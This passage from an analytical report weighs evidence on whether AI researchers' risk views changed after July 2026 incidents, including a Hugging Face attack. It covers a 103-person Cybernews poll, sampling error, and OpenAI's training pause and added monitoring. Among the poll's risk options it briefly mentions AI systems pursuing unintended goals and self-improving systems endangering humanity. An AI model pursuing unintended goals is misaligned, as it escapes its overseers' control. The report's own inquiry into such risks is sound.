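
No published survey has asked the same experts the same questions before and after July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals closed before the incidents, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure they would have influenced the results. That is a reasonable guess, but the size of the effect is unknown.

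The closest thing to an "after" measurement is a poll by the news site Cybernews, reported in Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI answered online. On the pace of the most advanced development, 39.2% wanted it slower, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups total 54.9%, which is probably the source of Sandle's "more than half".

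With so few respondents, the true share among similar researchers could be anywhere from about 45% to 65% because of sampling error alone. Cybernews had no earlier round to compare with, and the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 isn't a substitute because its question was about AI progress in general.

The poll gives some evidence that the Hugging Face attack did not shift researchers' main worry from people to AI systems. Three months after the attack, 37.9% chose misuse by people as the greatest risk of the next ten years, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The gap between misuse and unintended goals is probably too large to be chance. Even so, about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half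 (48.5%) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

Behaviour is firmer evidence than opinion, though only about a few organisations. OpenAI links its training pause to the attack, has accepted the cost of extra monitoring and plans to revise its framework. This shows that the incident changed the company's estimate of its own safety, or at least of how damaging another failure would be.

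An official who wants to know more could pay to question the same experts again and compare each person's new answers with their old ones. A second Cybernews poll of the same size would work less well. Two small samples differ a good deal by chance, so it would detect only a change of about 14 percentage points or more. The Forecasting Research Institute already has a suitable panel, with answers from the weeks before the attack. Repeating the questions on major harm events and release restrictions would show whether the experts' views changed over the summer, and whether the sceptics or those already worried changed more.
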